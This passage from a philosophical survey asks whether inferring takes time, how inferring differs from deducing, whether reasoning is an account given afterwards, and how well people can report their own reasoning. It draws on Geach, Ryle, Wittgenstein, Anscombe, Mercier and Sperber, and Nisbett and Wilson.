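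Matthew Soteriou reworked the argument in 2013. Suppose Dina judges that 91 is odd and then that 91 is not prime. Both judgments are about 91. If the parts of a judgment occurred in sequence, the part about 91 might belong to both judgments, and the first could run gradually into the second. If the parts have no order in time, sharing content does not make the two judgments overlap in time. Dina's judgments are then separate, countable items, and according to *On the Processuality of Thought*, neither has any duration. The same goes for inferring one thing from another.

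The last step is doubtful. McGinn, in *Thought and Time*, also thinks that the mind assembles the parts of a thought simultaneously, but he adds that this does not make the process instantaneous. A chord has no first or last note, yet it can sound for four seconds. Geach's defenders could answer that nobody spends four seconds judging that 91 is odd, but that is another appeal to how people talk. McGinn asks whether there could be beings who think the way humans speak, so that they could be interrupted mid-thought, and he finds the question hard to answer. If such beings are possible, then the lack of duration is a fact about human minds, and the concept of judging does not require it.

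Geach went further and held that nobody can, even in principle, assign a judgment a position in physical time. On his view, we can say that a man had a series of thoughts during a certain half-hour, but we cannot find a stretch of physical events that coincided with one of those thoughts. Soteriou found this mysterious, and so did D. L. Mouton, who replied to Geach in a 1969 article, "Thinking and Time". *On the Processuality of Thought* tries to make it less strange with the example of someone who realises over breakfast that one proposition follows from two others, and eats quickly so that he can write this down. In this example, the realisation happens during breakfast but at no precise moment.

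That is believable, but it does not help show that judgments lack duration. A party can become lively over an evening without anyone knowing in which minute it did. Reaching a summit takes no time because there is a moment at which the climber gets there. If a judgment has no such moment, judging is less like reaching a summit than its grammar makes it seem. People can also sometimes date their inferences fairly well, like the woman in Swartz's example who inferred at 2:03 that a postal strike had begun.

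Another difficulty is that judgments without duration, however many there are, cannot add up to half an hour of thinking, so something else must fill the time. *On the Processuality of Thought* allows for this, since it counts imagining a diagram and experimenting with it as an activity that one can time, interrupt and resume. But anyone who holds that inferring takes no time then needs a reason to say that this activity is not part of inferring.

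### Inferring and deducing

Alan White held in 1971 that to infer is to take up a position or change to one. In a passage that Hunter quotes, he pointed out that an examination paper can ask candidates to solve, prove or deduce something, but cannot sensibly ask them to infer it. People can try to deduce a result, and there are methods for doing so, but they cannot try to infer one. We can ask what Dina would infer from the evidence, but not how she would infer it. White also rejected Ryle's comparison of inferring to arriving, because people can try to arrive.

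Rumfitt's *Inference, Deduction, Logic* (2011) and Valaris's *Reasoning and Deducing* (2019) both follow White. As Kietzmann summarises them, deducing means tracing the logical connections among propositions, which takes time and is done intentionally. Inferring means adopting or revising a belief because it follows from what one already believes, and it neither takes time nor is under intentional control. Valaris uses this distinction against a definition that he thinks most philosophers accept, on which reasoning is a mental process that operates on contents and consists in adopting or revising some attitudes in light of others. He argues that nothing fits both parts of this definition. Deducing fits the first part, and inferring, which he also calls reasoning, fits the second.

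Deducing and inferring can each happen without the other. Suppose Dina wants to prove that there is no largest prime. She supposes that there is one, multiplies together all the primes up to it, adds 1, and works out that the result must have a prime factor she left out. She could spend ten minutes deducing things from a supposition she never believes. By contrast, Boghossian's man who wakes up and remembers the rain concludes that the streets are wet without working through any steps.

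This gives Kietzmann a better answer to the receipts case. The shopkeeper's adding is calculation, which belongs with deducing and takes several minutes, and she infers only in coming to accept the total, so he does not have to divide her addition into smaller and smaller steps. But this notion of inference is narrower than many philosophers want. Wright thought that any account should cover reasoning from suppositions, and Jenkins (2018), in *How inference isn't blind*, agrees that people can infer from things they merely suppose. Under the division that Rumfitt and Valaris propose, most of that reasoning would be deducing.

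The distinction also undermines Ryle's claim that nobody could begin to deduce something and not have time to finish. An exam candidate who is halfway through a derivation when the bell rings seems to have done that.

### Holding thoughts together

Boyle (2011), to whom Kietzmann acknowledges a debt, objects to processes for a different reason. In *'Making up Your Mind' and the Activity of Reason*, he argues against what he calls the Process Theory, which says that people determine what they believe only on certain occasions, by deliberating about a question and then making a judgment that changes their beliefs. He thinks this distorts the relation between people and their beliefs. In an earlier paper, which Hunter quotes, he compared the distorted version to the relation between a woman and her bicycle. She chose to acquire the bicycle and can keep it in good repair, but it remains a thing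 in her care. Boyle thinks her beliefs are hers in a closer way, as her actions are, and he calls the beliefs of a rational creature "acts of reason".

On Boyle's view, people exercise their reason in having beliefs, which can last for decades, so he does not replace a slow act with an instantaneous one. Remy would be exercising his reason in believing today that 91 is not prime, whatever he did at school. The philosopher Matthew Chrisman replied that looking after a system of beliefs is an ongoing activity, like looking after a flowerbed. Hunter thinks this comparison mistakes the object of the activity. A woman who sorts her books is sorting her possessions, not her "possessings", and a person who reconsiders how things are is likewise attending to the world, not to items in her mind.

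Other philosophers reject the process view because they think inferring unites several thoughts. Kietzmann mentions Sebastian Rödl and Stephen Engstrom, for whom reasoning and judging are acts of holding thoughts, or parts of thoughts, together at the same time. Jonas Held draws on Kant and treats inference as synthesis, the combining of several thoughts into one. On this approach, Dina would accept the verdict on the basis of the factors of 91 and the definition of a prime number, holding all three together in a single act. The view is appealing because if she no longer had the factors in mind when she reached the verdict, she would have no idea why it was true.

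But a carpenter can hold two boards together for a minute, and Dina could probably keep her short proof in view for that long. The unity of inferring is a reason to deny that it has phases, but something without phases can still last for some time.

Hunter uses this distinction. If someone holds a standing position for twenty seconds, the holding lasts twenty seconds, but it makes no sense to ask whether it was quick or slow, or whether it got faster near the end. In his terms, it lasted but took no time. He thinks every causing is like this, and that inferring is a causing. In his example, Jones sees hard rain, knows that strong rain melts snow, and concludes that the snow on the ski slopes will soon melt. On his view, her inferring is her causing herself to believe this, just as scratching a table is causing a scratch, rather than an event that then causes the belief.

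Hunter adds that people do not infer by doing something else, whereas they walk by moving their legs and assert things by making sounds or gestures. A speaker who has made only half of the sounds can be halfway through an assertion. But if Jones does not infer by doing something else, she cannot be halfway through an inference in this way.

His examples are weaker than this argument. He says a drop of acetone melts a piece of rubber for two minutes and that the melting takes no time, but people do say a solvent melted something slowly. He also compares inferring to crossing one's legs, which is a change of position, not just the cause of one. But crossing one's legs takes about a second, and a person can stop in the middle, so an act can be identical to a change and still have phases.

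Hunter's account fits holding a position better than arriving at one, and the inference most like holding a position is one that leaves a belief unchanged. In one example, Sarah believes that her son is not selling drugs. Two police officers show her new photographs and a signed witness statement, and after considering them carefully she still believes he is not. Hunter counts this as an inference because she sustains her belief in light of the evidence, even though she does not arrive at a new one.

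Hunter also thinks that philosophers look for inferences in the wrong place. Margaret believes that if it is raining, the snow will melt. Then she hears a weather report and concludes that it is raining. Hunter says that in coming to believe this, she already believes that the snow will melt. A novelist who has written that snow melts whenever it rains, and then writes that it is raining, does not have to add that the snow is melting. Valaris disagrees in *What Reasoning Might Be*, where he says that a person can believe *p* and *if p then q* without yet believing *q*. He seems to be right, because people often fail to connect two things they know. Dina could know the factors of 91 and the definition of a prime and connect them only when somebody asked. There would then be a time before she drew the conclusion and a time after it, even if drawing it took no time.

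### Judgment as the end of reasoning

An achievement can take no time and still be the end of a process. Winning a marathon, for example, takes no time, but it comes at the end of hours of running. So one could accept all that Kietzmann says about inferring and still think of reasoning as an extended activity that inferring completes.

Jenkins (2018) develops a view of this kind in *The Role of Judgment in Doxastic Agency*. He proposes that judging and coming to believe are typically one event under two descriptions, just as a couple's getting married is the same event as their becoming married. He offers this as an alternative to the common idea that judging causes belief. When Dina, who wants to know whether 91 is prime, judges that it is not, she takes herself to have found out. If her judgment only causes a belief that arrives afterwards, she has not found out yet, and whether she will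 is no longer up to her. Jenkins admits that this worry is not decisive, but he thinks it is serious enough to look for an alternative.

Boyle had argued that we cannot form a belief by judging. If Dina believes that 91 is not prime at the moment she judges it, then she already believes it, so she cannot be forming the belief by judging. If she does not believe it at that moment, the judgment can at best cause a later belief. Jenkins answers with the case of a boss who can fire people by saying "You're fired". The employee is jobless when the boss says it, but it does not follow that the employee was jobless beforehand. Likewise, if Dina believes that 91 is not prime when she judges it, it does not follow that she "already" believed it before then.

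This is a good reply, and it works best if judging is momentary. Saying "You're fired" takes about a second, so one can ask whether the employee still had a job halfway through, but a judgment that takes no time has no halfway point.

According to Jenkins, reasoning is an ordinary voluntary action that people can decide to do. They cannot decide to make a particular judgment, but judgments can still be part of their reasoning. He compares this to a pianist who plays a fast phrase intentionally, even if she never decides to strike one particular A with her ring finger. The final judgment is part of the reasoning, just as that note is part of the phrase.

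Other recent philosophers describe reasoning similarly. Vermaire (2024) imagines a woman called Winifred who pauses to consider, recalls that it is Sunday, and recalls that the local stores do not sell liquor on Sundays. The inference is the "crucial further step" that comes next. Ziff (2024), in *How to make up your mind*, calls conscious reasoning "a voluntary activity with an involuntary conclusion".

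Inferring is only partly like winning a marathon. Nobody can win without running the race, but the man who remembers the rain and concludes that the streets are wet did not search for anything first. Inferring may be more like reaching a summit, which a climber can do on foot and a tourist can do by helicopter. Reasoning often leads up to an inference, but it is not obvious that it has to.

Christopher Mole raises a different challenge in his chapter *The process of inference*, in the collection *Process, Action, and Experience* (2018). He thinks that explaining inferences through states of belief faces problems that can't be solved, and that earlier philosophers did better by treating mental events and processes as more basic than states. This is compatible with Kietzmann's view, since a momentary event could be basic too. But it counts against Ryle's positive suggestion, which Hunter also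 rejects, that an inference is just the onset of a state of belief. If that were so, we would have to understand the state before we could understand the inference.

### How much of the dispute is about words

Much of the disagreement disappears if "reasoning" means the extended activity and "inferring" means the step that completes it. Everyone can accept that Dina's search took time and that a phone call could have interrupted it. What they call "inferring" is partly up to them. *On the Processuality of Thought* points out that "having inferred what follows" from a claim can refer to a stretch of work or to the separate inferences within it. Ziff lists inferring, like squinting and searching one's memory, among the effortful things people do to help themselves consider evidence, while White held that nobody can even try to infer.

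A review of the essay collection *Inference and Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the same split among the contributors. Some treat inference as a process, others as the accomplishment of a conscious subject who understands how the premises and conclusion are related. The reviewer thought that some of their most conspicuous disagreements were less deep than they appeared. The word "accomplishment" can be confusing here, because accomplishments in the grammatical sense take time.

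Philosophers who agreed on vocabulary could still disagree about what people are responsible for when they reason. Hunter quotes the philosopher David Owens, who imagines someone wondering whether John is a murderer. She can decide to attend to his bloody shirt and his absence from work, but she has no control over what she then concludes. On this view, which Jenkins calls "mental ballistics", people launch their thinking and then wait to see where it lands. Jenkins thinks philosophers are drawn to this view when they explain inference as earlier thoughts causing a conclusion, though he concedes that he has found no argument that the causal explanation commits them to it.

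People can conduct a search well and still draw a bad conclusion from it, which is a problem for the ballistic picture. Valaris describes a man called Tom, who believes that certain spots on the face are the mark of a demon and mean that death is near. Tom sees these spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will soon die. He happens to be right, because the spots are a symptom of an advanced disease. Tom looked at Bob's face carefully enough, but he was wrong about what the spots were evidence of. Valaris also notes that people criticise bad inferences as hasty or biased, while they treat someone who misreads a facial expression more like the victim of an illusion. "Hasty" could describe a search that ended too soon, but "biased" often describes a conclusion drawn from a good search.

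Ziff's involuntary conclusion makes that criticism harder to explain, unless people can be responsible for what they do involuntarily. Jenkins's comparison with the pianist helps, since a wrong note is her mistake even if she did not decide to play it. Hunter goes further and argues that many inferences are voluntary, because a person with good but inconclusive evidence can reasonably either draw the conclusion or hold off. That fits Sarah but not Dina, who cannot reasonably suspend judgment about 7 times 13. These positions differ over whether the final step is something the person does, and each could be true whether that step takes a quarter of a second or no time.

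The other substantial disagreement is whether Dina's earlier thinking causes her to accept the verdict, or whether she unites her earlier thoughts in accepting it. Koziolek takes the causal view. Valaris, in *Reasoning and Regress*, rejects the assumption that believing something by reasoning is simply having a belief with the right causal history. He holds that reasoning consists partly in beliefs about what follows from what. Kietzmann (2018), in *Inference and the taking condition*, argues that taking one's reasons to support a conclusion is an aspect of believing that conclusion, not a separate belief. For Jenkins, whether an act of acceptance is an inference depends on the person's awareness that she is inferring, not on how the act came about.

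These accounts handle the case of the book that falls off Dina's desk more easily, because they don't need to specify which causal routes are deviant. Dina accepts that 91 is not prime on the basis of the printed list rather than the factors, so she has not inferred it from the factors. But Jenkins's version does not cover Siegel's customer at the post office, who responds to the clerk's manner without knowing what she is responding to.

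The receipts case also raises a further problem for them. Suppose that a week later the shopkeeper still believes that she took $1,943.74, but thinks that Monday's share was $233.39. If she has the other days right, adding up the figures she now believes would give $1,747.89. She cannot be holding her total together with Monday's real takings of $429.24, because she no longer believes that figure. Dividing the addition into steps does not help, since the question is what her belief rests on now. On a causal account, the total is right even though her memory of Monday is wrong because the $429.24 went into it. Someone who explains inferring as a uniting act could say that her memory has preserved the result, as Burge said of long proofs, but then the history of the belief matters after all. The most promising position may be a mixed one like Blake-Turner's, on which the premises cause the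 conclusion and the person, in drawing it, commits herself to the premises supporting it.

Gus is the opposite case, because his factors came too late to cause his verdict. But he now holds the factors and the verdict together, as Dina does. If he keeps his verdict in light of the factors, that seems to be an inference on Hunter's account.

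## The view that reasoning is an account given afterwards

Remy says that 91 is not prime. When somebody asks how he knows, he says, "It's 7 times 13, so it isn't." This answer has a premise, a "so" and a conclusion, but nothing like it went through his mind before he first spoke. Some philosophers think much of what people call reasoning is like this. They think the steps belong to the account a person gives, and that it is a mistake to look for them in the thinking that came before.

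This view has a weak version and a strong one. On the weak version, people did infer something, but they reconstruct the steps afterwards and may make them neater than they were. The strong version doesn't require an earlier event of inferring. It says that the fact that Dina inferred her verdict from the factors is just the fact that it is correct to interpret her as holding the verdict for that reason. Evidence that people tidy up their reasoning would support the weak version, but it would not show that correct interpretation is all there is to inferring. Most of the philosophers whom people cite for the strong version support the weak one instead, and Anscombe arguably supports neither.

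### Words for finished arguments

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, compared someone working out a theory to a farmer making a path. The farmer digs and rolls gravel so that he can later stroll along the path without effort. Similarly, a detective or mathematician goes through a messy period of false starts, muttered questions and rubbed-out diagrams, and afterwards can explain the result with ease. Ryle complained that philosophers find orderly premises and conclusions in the explanation and then assume that matching acts of judging and inferring must have occurred during the messy period.

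Ryle thought ordinary people's stories about themselves did not support this assumption. He imagined asking a man called John Doe how many such acts he performed before breakfast, whether he enjoyed his passage from premises to conclusion, and whether the breakfast bell stopped him halfway. Doe could answer questions like these about a walk, but he would not know how to begin answering them about his inferences. Ryle concluded that words such as "judgment" and "inference" are for assessing finished arguments, as a referee does, and that philosophers misuse them when they describe what a thinker did from moment to moment.

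Ryle answered the objection that a printed argument must come from an earlier act of reasoning, as a footprint comes from a foot. He said that when philosophers try to describe the thought behind a remark like "tomorrow cannot be Sunday, unless today is Saturday", they only come up with the same remark said silently. If the spoken remark needs a thought behind it to give it meaning, so does the silent one. He added that by the same logic every long division on paper would need a hidden act of dividing behind it, and people would need a Faculty of Long Division.

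This is a good argument against using hidden sentences to explain why spoken ones have meaning. It is less effective against Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who also believe in sentence-like thoughts but use them to explain experimental results.

Ryle did not deny that people discover things by inference. His detective gets some clues on Tuesday, and on Wednesday he first tells himself that the poacher could not have killed the squire, so the gamekeeper did. He later repeats this to his superior and again in court. According to Ryle, he draws the conclusion each time, although he made the discovery only once. There may not even have been a moment of discovery. The clues may have seemed barely relevant at first, and the gaps in the case against the gamekeeper may have shrunk over several days until none were left and the detective was ready to draw his conclusion.

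Ryle's own account of the verbs is a problem for his view here. He grouped "conclude" and "deduce" with "arrive" and "checkmate", as verbs used primarily to report that someone has got something, and he treated the "I conclude" of the courtroom as a derived use. If so, the primary use belongs in a biography. The detective got his conclusion on Wednesday, or at least some time that week. Ryle was right that explaining an argument doesn't replay its discovery, but it doesn't follow that there is no event for "infer" to report.

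Ryle's other main argument is about the taking condition. Philosophers who accept Priority think a person first sees that the premises support the conclusion and then draws it. Ryle thought they had the order backwards. Nobody can see that one thing follows from another until somebody has at least tried out the argument, just as an audience can't see a joke until somebody has made it. Similarly, people don't accept an anagram's solution before solving it. Blake-Turner and Hlobil reached a similar conclusion much later using Carroll's regress.

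Ryle still distinguishes using an argument from reciting one. To use an argument, a person must say "this, so that" (aloud, silently or in writing) knowing that the premises entitle them to the conclusion, and the test is whether they can use the same argument elsewhere. Remy has the argument if he can go on to say that 119 is 7 times 17, so it isn't prime either, but a child who has only memorised his sentence about 91 does not. The test doesn't depend on how an onlooker interprets Remy. Ryle therefore supports the weak version, since he thinks both that the orderly steps come with the explanation and that people make discoveries by inferring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* denies that he thought talk about minds was only talk about behaviour, a view that would have made it easier to read the strong version into him.

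Ryle would not have called Dina's trial divisions inferences. He pointed out that people do not call the result of a multiplication a "conclusion", or a mistake in one a "fallacy". On this usage, Dina calculates that 91 is 7 times 13 and infers only that it is not prime. White later proposed a similar distinction between deducing and inferring.

In a 1945 paper quoted in Longworth (2025), *Gilbert Ryle as a Fidgetty Cook Wilsonian*, Ryle accepted that an intelligent reasoner "is knowing" rules of inference whenever he reasons. He explained this as knowing how to move from acknowledging one fact to acknowledging others. By 1949 he denied that knowing could be an occurrence, and Longworth does not find his reasons for the change compelling. The 1945 wording suits the weak version better, because a reasoner who moves from one fact to another has done something before explaining it.

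### The way someone went, and a way that leads there

Wittgenstein drew a distinction that fits Dina and Remy well. In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in 1933 and 1934, he imagines showing a man a sample, telling him that its colour is "red", and then ordering him to paint a red patch. When someone asks the man why he painted this colour, he points to the sample and says that the patch matches it. He has given a reason, which for Wittgenstein means showing a way that leads to the action. Sometimes this is the way the person went, and other times it is a different way that leads to the same place and follows accepted rules.

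Dina describes the route she took. Remy describes a route that leads to his answer, but he did not take it. Gus took the route he describes, but only after he had reached his answer by another one.

In lectures from about the same time, Wittgenstein said that a reason may be nothing more than the one a person gives when asked. This is as near as he comes to the strong version. If Remy's reason is whatever he says it is, no fact about what he was thinking beforehand could make him wrong. But Wittgenstein said only that a reason *may* be like this. In the same lectures he gave the example of multiplying 13 by 25, where the person reaches 325 by the calculation that also justifies it. The contrast in the *Blue Book* also depends on there being a fact about which way the person went. Someone who believed the strong version would have little use for that contrast, so on balance Wittgenstein supports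 the weak one.

Wittgenstein is also famous for separating reasons from causes, which he called "two different orders of things" (quoted in Queloz 2017, *Two Orders of Things*). He thought that experiments can discover causes but do not produce reasons. This separation helps the strong version less than it may seem to. If the factors are Dina's reason without being a cause of her belief, something else must make them her reason, and the way she would explain and defend her belief is an obvious candidate. However, Queloz's *The Chain of Reasons* describes Wittgenstein's reasons as considerations that guide people as well as justifying and explaining what they believe. A consideration that comes to Remy after he has answered cannot have guided him to his answer, even if it justifies it.

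Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein's, had a related idea about action. Aristotle described a "practical syllogism", an argument that starts from something a person wants and ends in an action. In section 42 of *Intention* (1957), Anscombe took it to describe an order present in intentional action, not a mental process people go through.

Suppose a woman is moving a table. Asked why, she says she is getting it over to the window. Asked why she is doing that, she says she wants to serve dinner there. Thompson (1998) points out in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on the book of that name, that these answers reverse the order in which someone would reason from the end to the means. That reasoning would start with dinner by the window and finish with moving the table. The woman need not have recited either series to herself.

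On Frey's (2023) reading of Anscombe, the agent's practical thought gives an intentional action its structure, and the syllogism displays that structure. The woman carries the table towards the window and not the kitchen because of the dinner, and she knows this while she is carrying it, so neither she nor whoever asks her adds the order later. Anscombe rejects the assumption that reasons must appear as earlier steps, but she does not say that people supply them afterwards.

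Anscombe also recognised what she called "interpretative" motives, such as friendship, which explain an action by presenting it in a certain light. These are the best support in her book for the strong version. But they explain actions, and it is not obvious that they can also explain beliefs. Moving a table has parts that can be put in order, and so does Dina's search, but her belief that 91 is not prime does not seem to have parts.

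### Separate steps and continuous thinking

The weak version also comes from the suspicion that thinking is continuous while arguments are made of separate steps. *On the Processuality of Thought* describes this view in order to reject it. On this view, a continuous process guides the inferences that people state in words or draw in diagrams, but the stated inferences cannot show the process as it really is because they are separate items. If that were right, even Dina's honest account, "I tried 2, then 3, then 5, then 7", would distort what happened by dividing her thinking where it had no divisions.

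Geach's defenders answer that the thoughts are separate, so there is no continuous process for the account to distort. One could also accept that the process is continuous but deny that the account distorts it. An example that Ryle used for another purpose helps here. A soldier reading a map finds nothing on the hillside that looks like the 300-foot contour line, but he can still use the line to tell how high he is, and a mapmaker can put it in the wrong place. Similarly, Dina's list of divisors could be accurate even if her attention slid gradually from one to the next, but it would be wrong if she had tried 7 first.

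Salto (2025), in *Logical Deductive Processes as Time Consuming Events*, notes that the best psychological theories of how people make deductions describe them using mental models, rules of thumb or social practices, none of which is itself a logical deduction. A valid argument, understood as an abstract structure, does not happen at any time. Together, these claims seem to imply that there are no deductive inferences, since nothing would be both a deduction and an event in someone's mind.

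One way out is to say that deductive inferences *represent* deductive processes rather than exemplify them. A drawing of a triangle exemplifies triangularity because it has three sides, while the word "triangle" represents the shape without having any sides. On this proposal, Dina's thinking represents the proof about 91 in the way the word represents the shape. Her thinking need not have the structure of modus ponens, even though she arrives at a representation of an argument that does. Salto credits Rudnicki and Łukowski (2024) with examples that point in this direction, but says that to his knowledge nobody has stated the proposal in full. He thinks many people assume it without saying so.

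This is a form of the weak version. Something does happen when Dina draws her conclusion, but the logical form belongs to what she represents. The argument for this view has a gap, because a description of a process can leave out what the process accomplishes. A description of a calculator's circuits need not mention addition, even though the calculator adds. Similarly, a psychologist's description of Dina might leave out logic even though she is making a deduction.

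Salto tries to close this gap by distinguishing an instance of an argument from an execution of it. He compares an instance to a program's code, which has the same structure in every copy. An execution is more like the record of one run, including the instructions the machine carried out and the time and energy they took. Students can learn Gauss's arguments without going through the inferences that led Gauss to them. On Salto's view, a deductive inference would be an event that both executes an argument and is an instance of it. Whether people make any such inferences is an empirical question.

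He sketches an experiment that would record brain activity during modus ponens. In one set of problems, the experimenters would increase the number of nested "ifs" while keeping the subject matter constant. In another, they would keep a single modus ponens and increase the number of separate items it mentions. A signal that changed with the nesting but not with the content might reflect the execution of a deduction, but it might also reflect effort, because problems with more nesting may be harder. Still, he treats the existence of deductive events as an open question, and the philosophers who say that deductions are only represented seem to have settled it too early.

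### Reasons meant for other people

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber set out the best-known psychological theory of this kind in a 2011 article, "Why Do Humans Reason?", and extended it in a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*. They argue that people produce reasons mainly to justify themselves to others and to persuade them. They think reasoning evolved for this exchange with other people, whereas the usual view is that a person reasons alone to reach better beliefs and then perhaps shares the result. They regard solitary reasoning as a less typical use of the ability.

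If Mercier and Sperber are right, it makes sense that people look mostly for reasons on their own side and often settle for weak ones. This is a poor way to find the truth alone, but it is reasonable for someone who expects an opponent to argue the other side and object to weak reasons. The theory also predicts that people judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own, because a listener has to avoid being misled. Mercier and Sperber also draw on experiments on how people explain their own choices, which belong with the evidence about self-report.

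They do not think that inference itself comes afterwards. They use "inference" broadly, for getting new information from information already available, and they think humans and other animals do this constantly through specialised mechanisms that work mostly outside awareness. Gus's hunch about 91 could well have been an inference in this sense, perhaps because the number resembled other multiples of 7 he had come across. His later search for factors also involves inference, because on their theory an intuitive mechanism that specialises in reasons produces a person's sense that one thing is a good reason for another.

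Mercier and Sperber support the weak version and contradict the strong one. They explain how people produce reasons by appealing to inferences that happen whether or not anyone could interpret them. Boghossian would not call most of these processes inferences, because the person doesn't take the premises to support the conclusion. But that disagreement is about how to use the word, and both sides accept that an event leads to the conclusion.

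Reasons given afterwards can also produce a belief in somebody else. Suppose Remy's sister thinks that 91 is prime. He says, "It's 7 times 13," and she checks the multiplication and changes her mind. Remy hadn't used the factors to reach his own answer that day, so the argument was post hoc for him, but his sister reached her conclusion through it. This is what one would expect if arguments are largely for other people.

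### Whether correct interpretation could be enough

Nobody discussed so far defends the strong version outright, but it is attractive because it avoids several problems of the other views. It doesn't require a hidden middle phase between premises and conclusion, or an instantaneous act. It also seems to avoid the need to specify which causal routes are deviant, because it doesn't treat inferring as a causal route.

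The standard objection comes from Donald Davidson. According to *Intention and Reasons for Action*, he argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that the primary reason for an action is its cause. He pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it *for* that reason. The word "because" has to mark that difference, and Davidson thought a causal connection best explained what it adds. Queloz describes the view that reasons are causes as the current orthodoxy in the philosophy of action.

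The point also applies to belief. In the case where the book falls off Dina's desk, an interpreter who looked only at the reasons she has and her beliefs would say that she inferred her verdict from the factors, but she took it from the printed list.

A defender of the strong version can reply that this interpreter was careless. A correct interpretation has to fit everything Dina would say and do, including how she would react to new information. If somebody told her right away that the list was full of misprints, she might say, "Oh, then I'd better think about it," and only then use the factors. That would show that her belief had rested on the list. This reply makes interpretation much more demanding, but the interpreter still doesn't need to know anything about the mechanism in Dina's head.

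But if the right interpretation depends on whether Dina would have given up her belief without the list, then it depends on whether she held it because of the list. Davidson would say that this is a causal matter, even if we call it interpretation. Other people may find out what her belief rested on by interpreting her, but their interpretation did not make it rest on the list. Queloz argues that Wittgenstein may have been closer to Davidson than the usual story of their disagreement suggests, so someone can separate reasons from causes without accepting the strong version.

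This view may also lead to a regress, because interpreting people requires inference. For example, a friend hears Dina mutter "five doesn't go" and infers that she is testing divisors. If Dina's inference consists in the friend's interpretation of her, then the friend's inference must consist in someone else's interpretation of the friend, and so on without end, which means no inference would ever get started.

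The strong version can avoid this, because it says only that Dina must be correctly *interpretable*. The interpretations need only be possible, so no infinite series of them has to happen first, as the takings in Carroll's regress would. An endless series of possible interpretations is no more troubling than the endless series of whole numbers.

The reply answers the regress objection but leaves a problem of circularity. A defender of the strong version still has to explain what makes an interpretation correct. A natural answer is that the correct interpretation is the one a well-informed person would infer from the evidence, but this explains inferring in terms of inferring. The defender could accept the circularity and say that people can only understand inferring and interpreting together. That is a respectable position in philosophy, but it no longer explains what inferring consists in,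 as the strong version was meant to.

The case of 91 is the hardest for the strong version of this view. Dina, Remy and Gus can each defend every word of the same sentence. If inferring consists in fitting this account, all three seem to have made the same inference, despite their different histories.

Here too, the defender can say that an interpreter should look further than one sentence. If asked whether he had just worked it out, Remy would say that he remembered it from school, and Gus would admit that he had a hunch. Given these answers, the three can no longer be interpreted in the same way, and the strong version seems to give the right result about each of them.

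This reply doesn't help if we change the example. Suppose that a year later Gus has forgotten his hunch. He sincerely believes that he tried 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn, and he would now answer every question exactly as Dina would. If correct interpretation depends only on what the two of them would now say and do, then the strong version implies that Gus originally inferred his verdict from the factors. That is false, because he had no factors when he reached it.

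The defender might then let the interpreter use facts about the past, such as the fact that Gus blurted out his answer a year ago before picking up a pencil. That gives the right result, but only because the interpretation now has to fit what happened. Thompson takes an example from Anscombe in which a detective follows a shopper and lists what he puts in his basket. If the list doesn't match the basket, the detective has to correct the list. An account of how Gus reached his verdict must likewise match what happened, but the strong version was supposed to do without that requirement.

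The strong version works better as an account of what Gus's belief rests on now, which his history does not necessarily determine. But if the dispositional account of basing is right, even what his belief rests on now depends on what he would do if he lost the factors, and he could be wrong about that too.

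## What people can report about their own reasoning

A year after his lucky guess, Gus sincerely says that he found the factors of 91 first. Psychologists have run many experiments on how often people make this kind of mistake when they explain their own answers. Usually the experimenters secretly control something that affects a person's answer, so that they know part of what produced it, and then ask the person to explain the answer.

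### Plausible causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. On their view, people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how they made it.

In their best-known experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

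Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why position had this effect, but they suggested that shoppers may habitually hold off on the first things they see in favour of later ones. If so, a shopper who denied that position mattered was partly right, since she had been comparing stockings and never thought about where they lay. But if she said she chose the last pair for its finer weave, she was wrong about what set it apart, because all four pairs had the same weave.

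In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, some of which the experimenters had chosen to prompt particular answers later. For example, learning "ocean–moon" was supposed to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs raised the rate of the intended answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

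This evidence is weaker than it looks. If 10 per cent of students would have given the intended answer anyway, about half of those who gave it did not need the cue, and "my mother uses Tide" may have been a correct explanation for some of them. The link between the moon and a detergent is also an association, like the one that led Ron from Harry's recommendation to a new burrito place. People could be bad at noticing associations and still know what they inferred their conclusions from.

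Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment that is closer to reasoning. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked around the room, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." One of them, a psychology professor, described an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

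After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint. But even they may have been guessing. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord did not help people solve the problem. When he did this before giving the real hint, everyone who saw both said the twirling had helped and the real hint had not.

The most direct test of Nisbett and Wilson's theory was an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her intelligence, likability, sympathy and flexibility, and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how facts like these would affect someone's ratings.

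For the intelligence rating, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the five facts, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other ratings, the readers' correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14, and the outsiders' guesses were about as inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is no evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

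That is a useful standard, but the data cover only five facts, so each correlation compares five pairs of averages. With so few points, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value almost anywhere between −0.85 and 0.91. Averages can also hide what individuals knew about themselves, since the spilled coffee might have put one reader off and made another like the applicant more. Critics who reanalysed the data argued that the original statistical tests were inappropriate and that the readers did have some access to their own mental processes.

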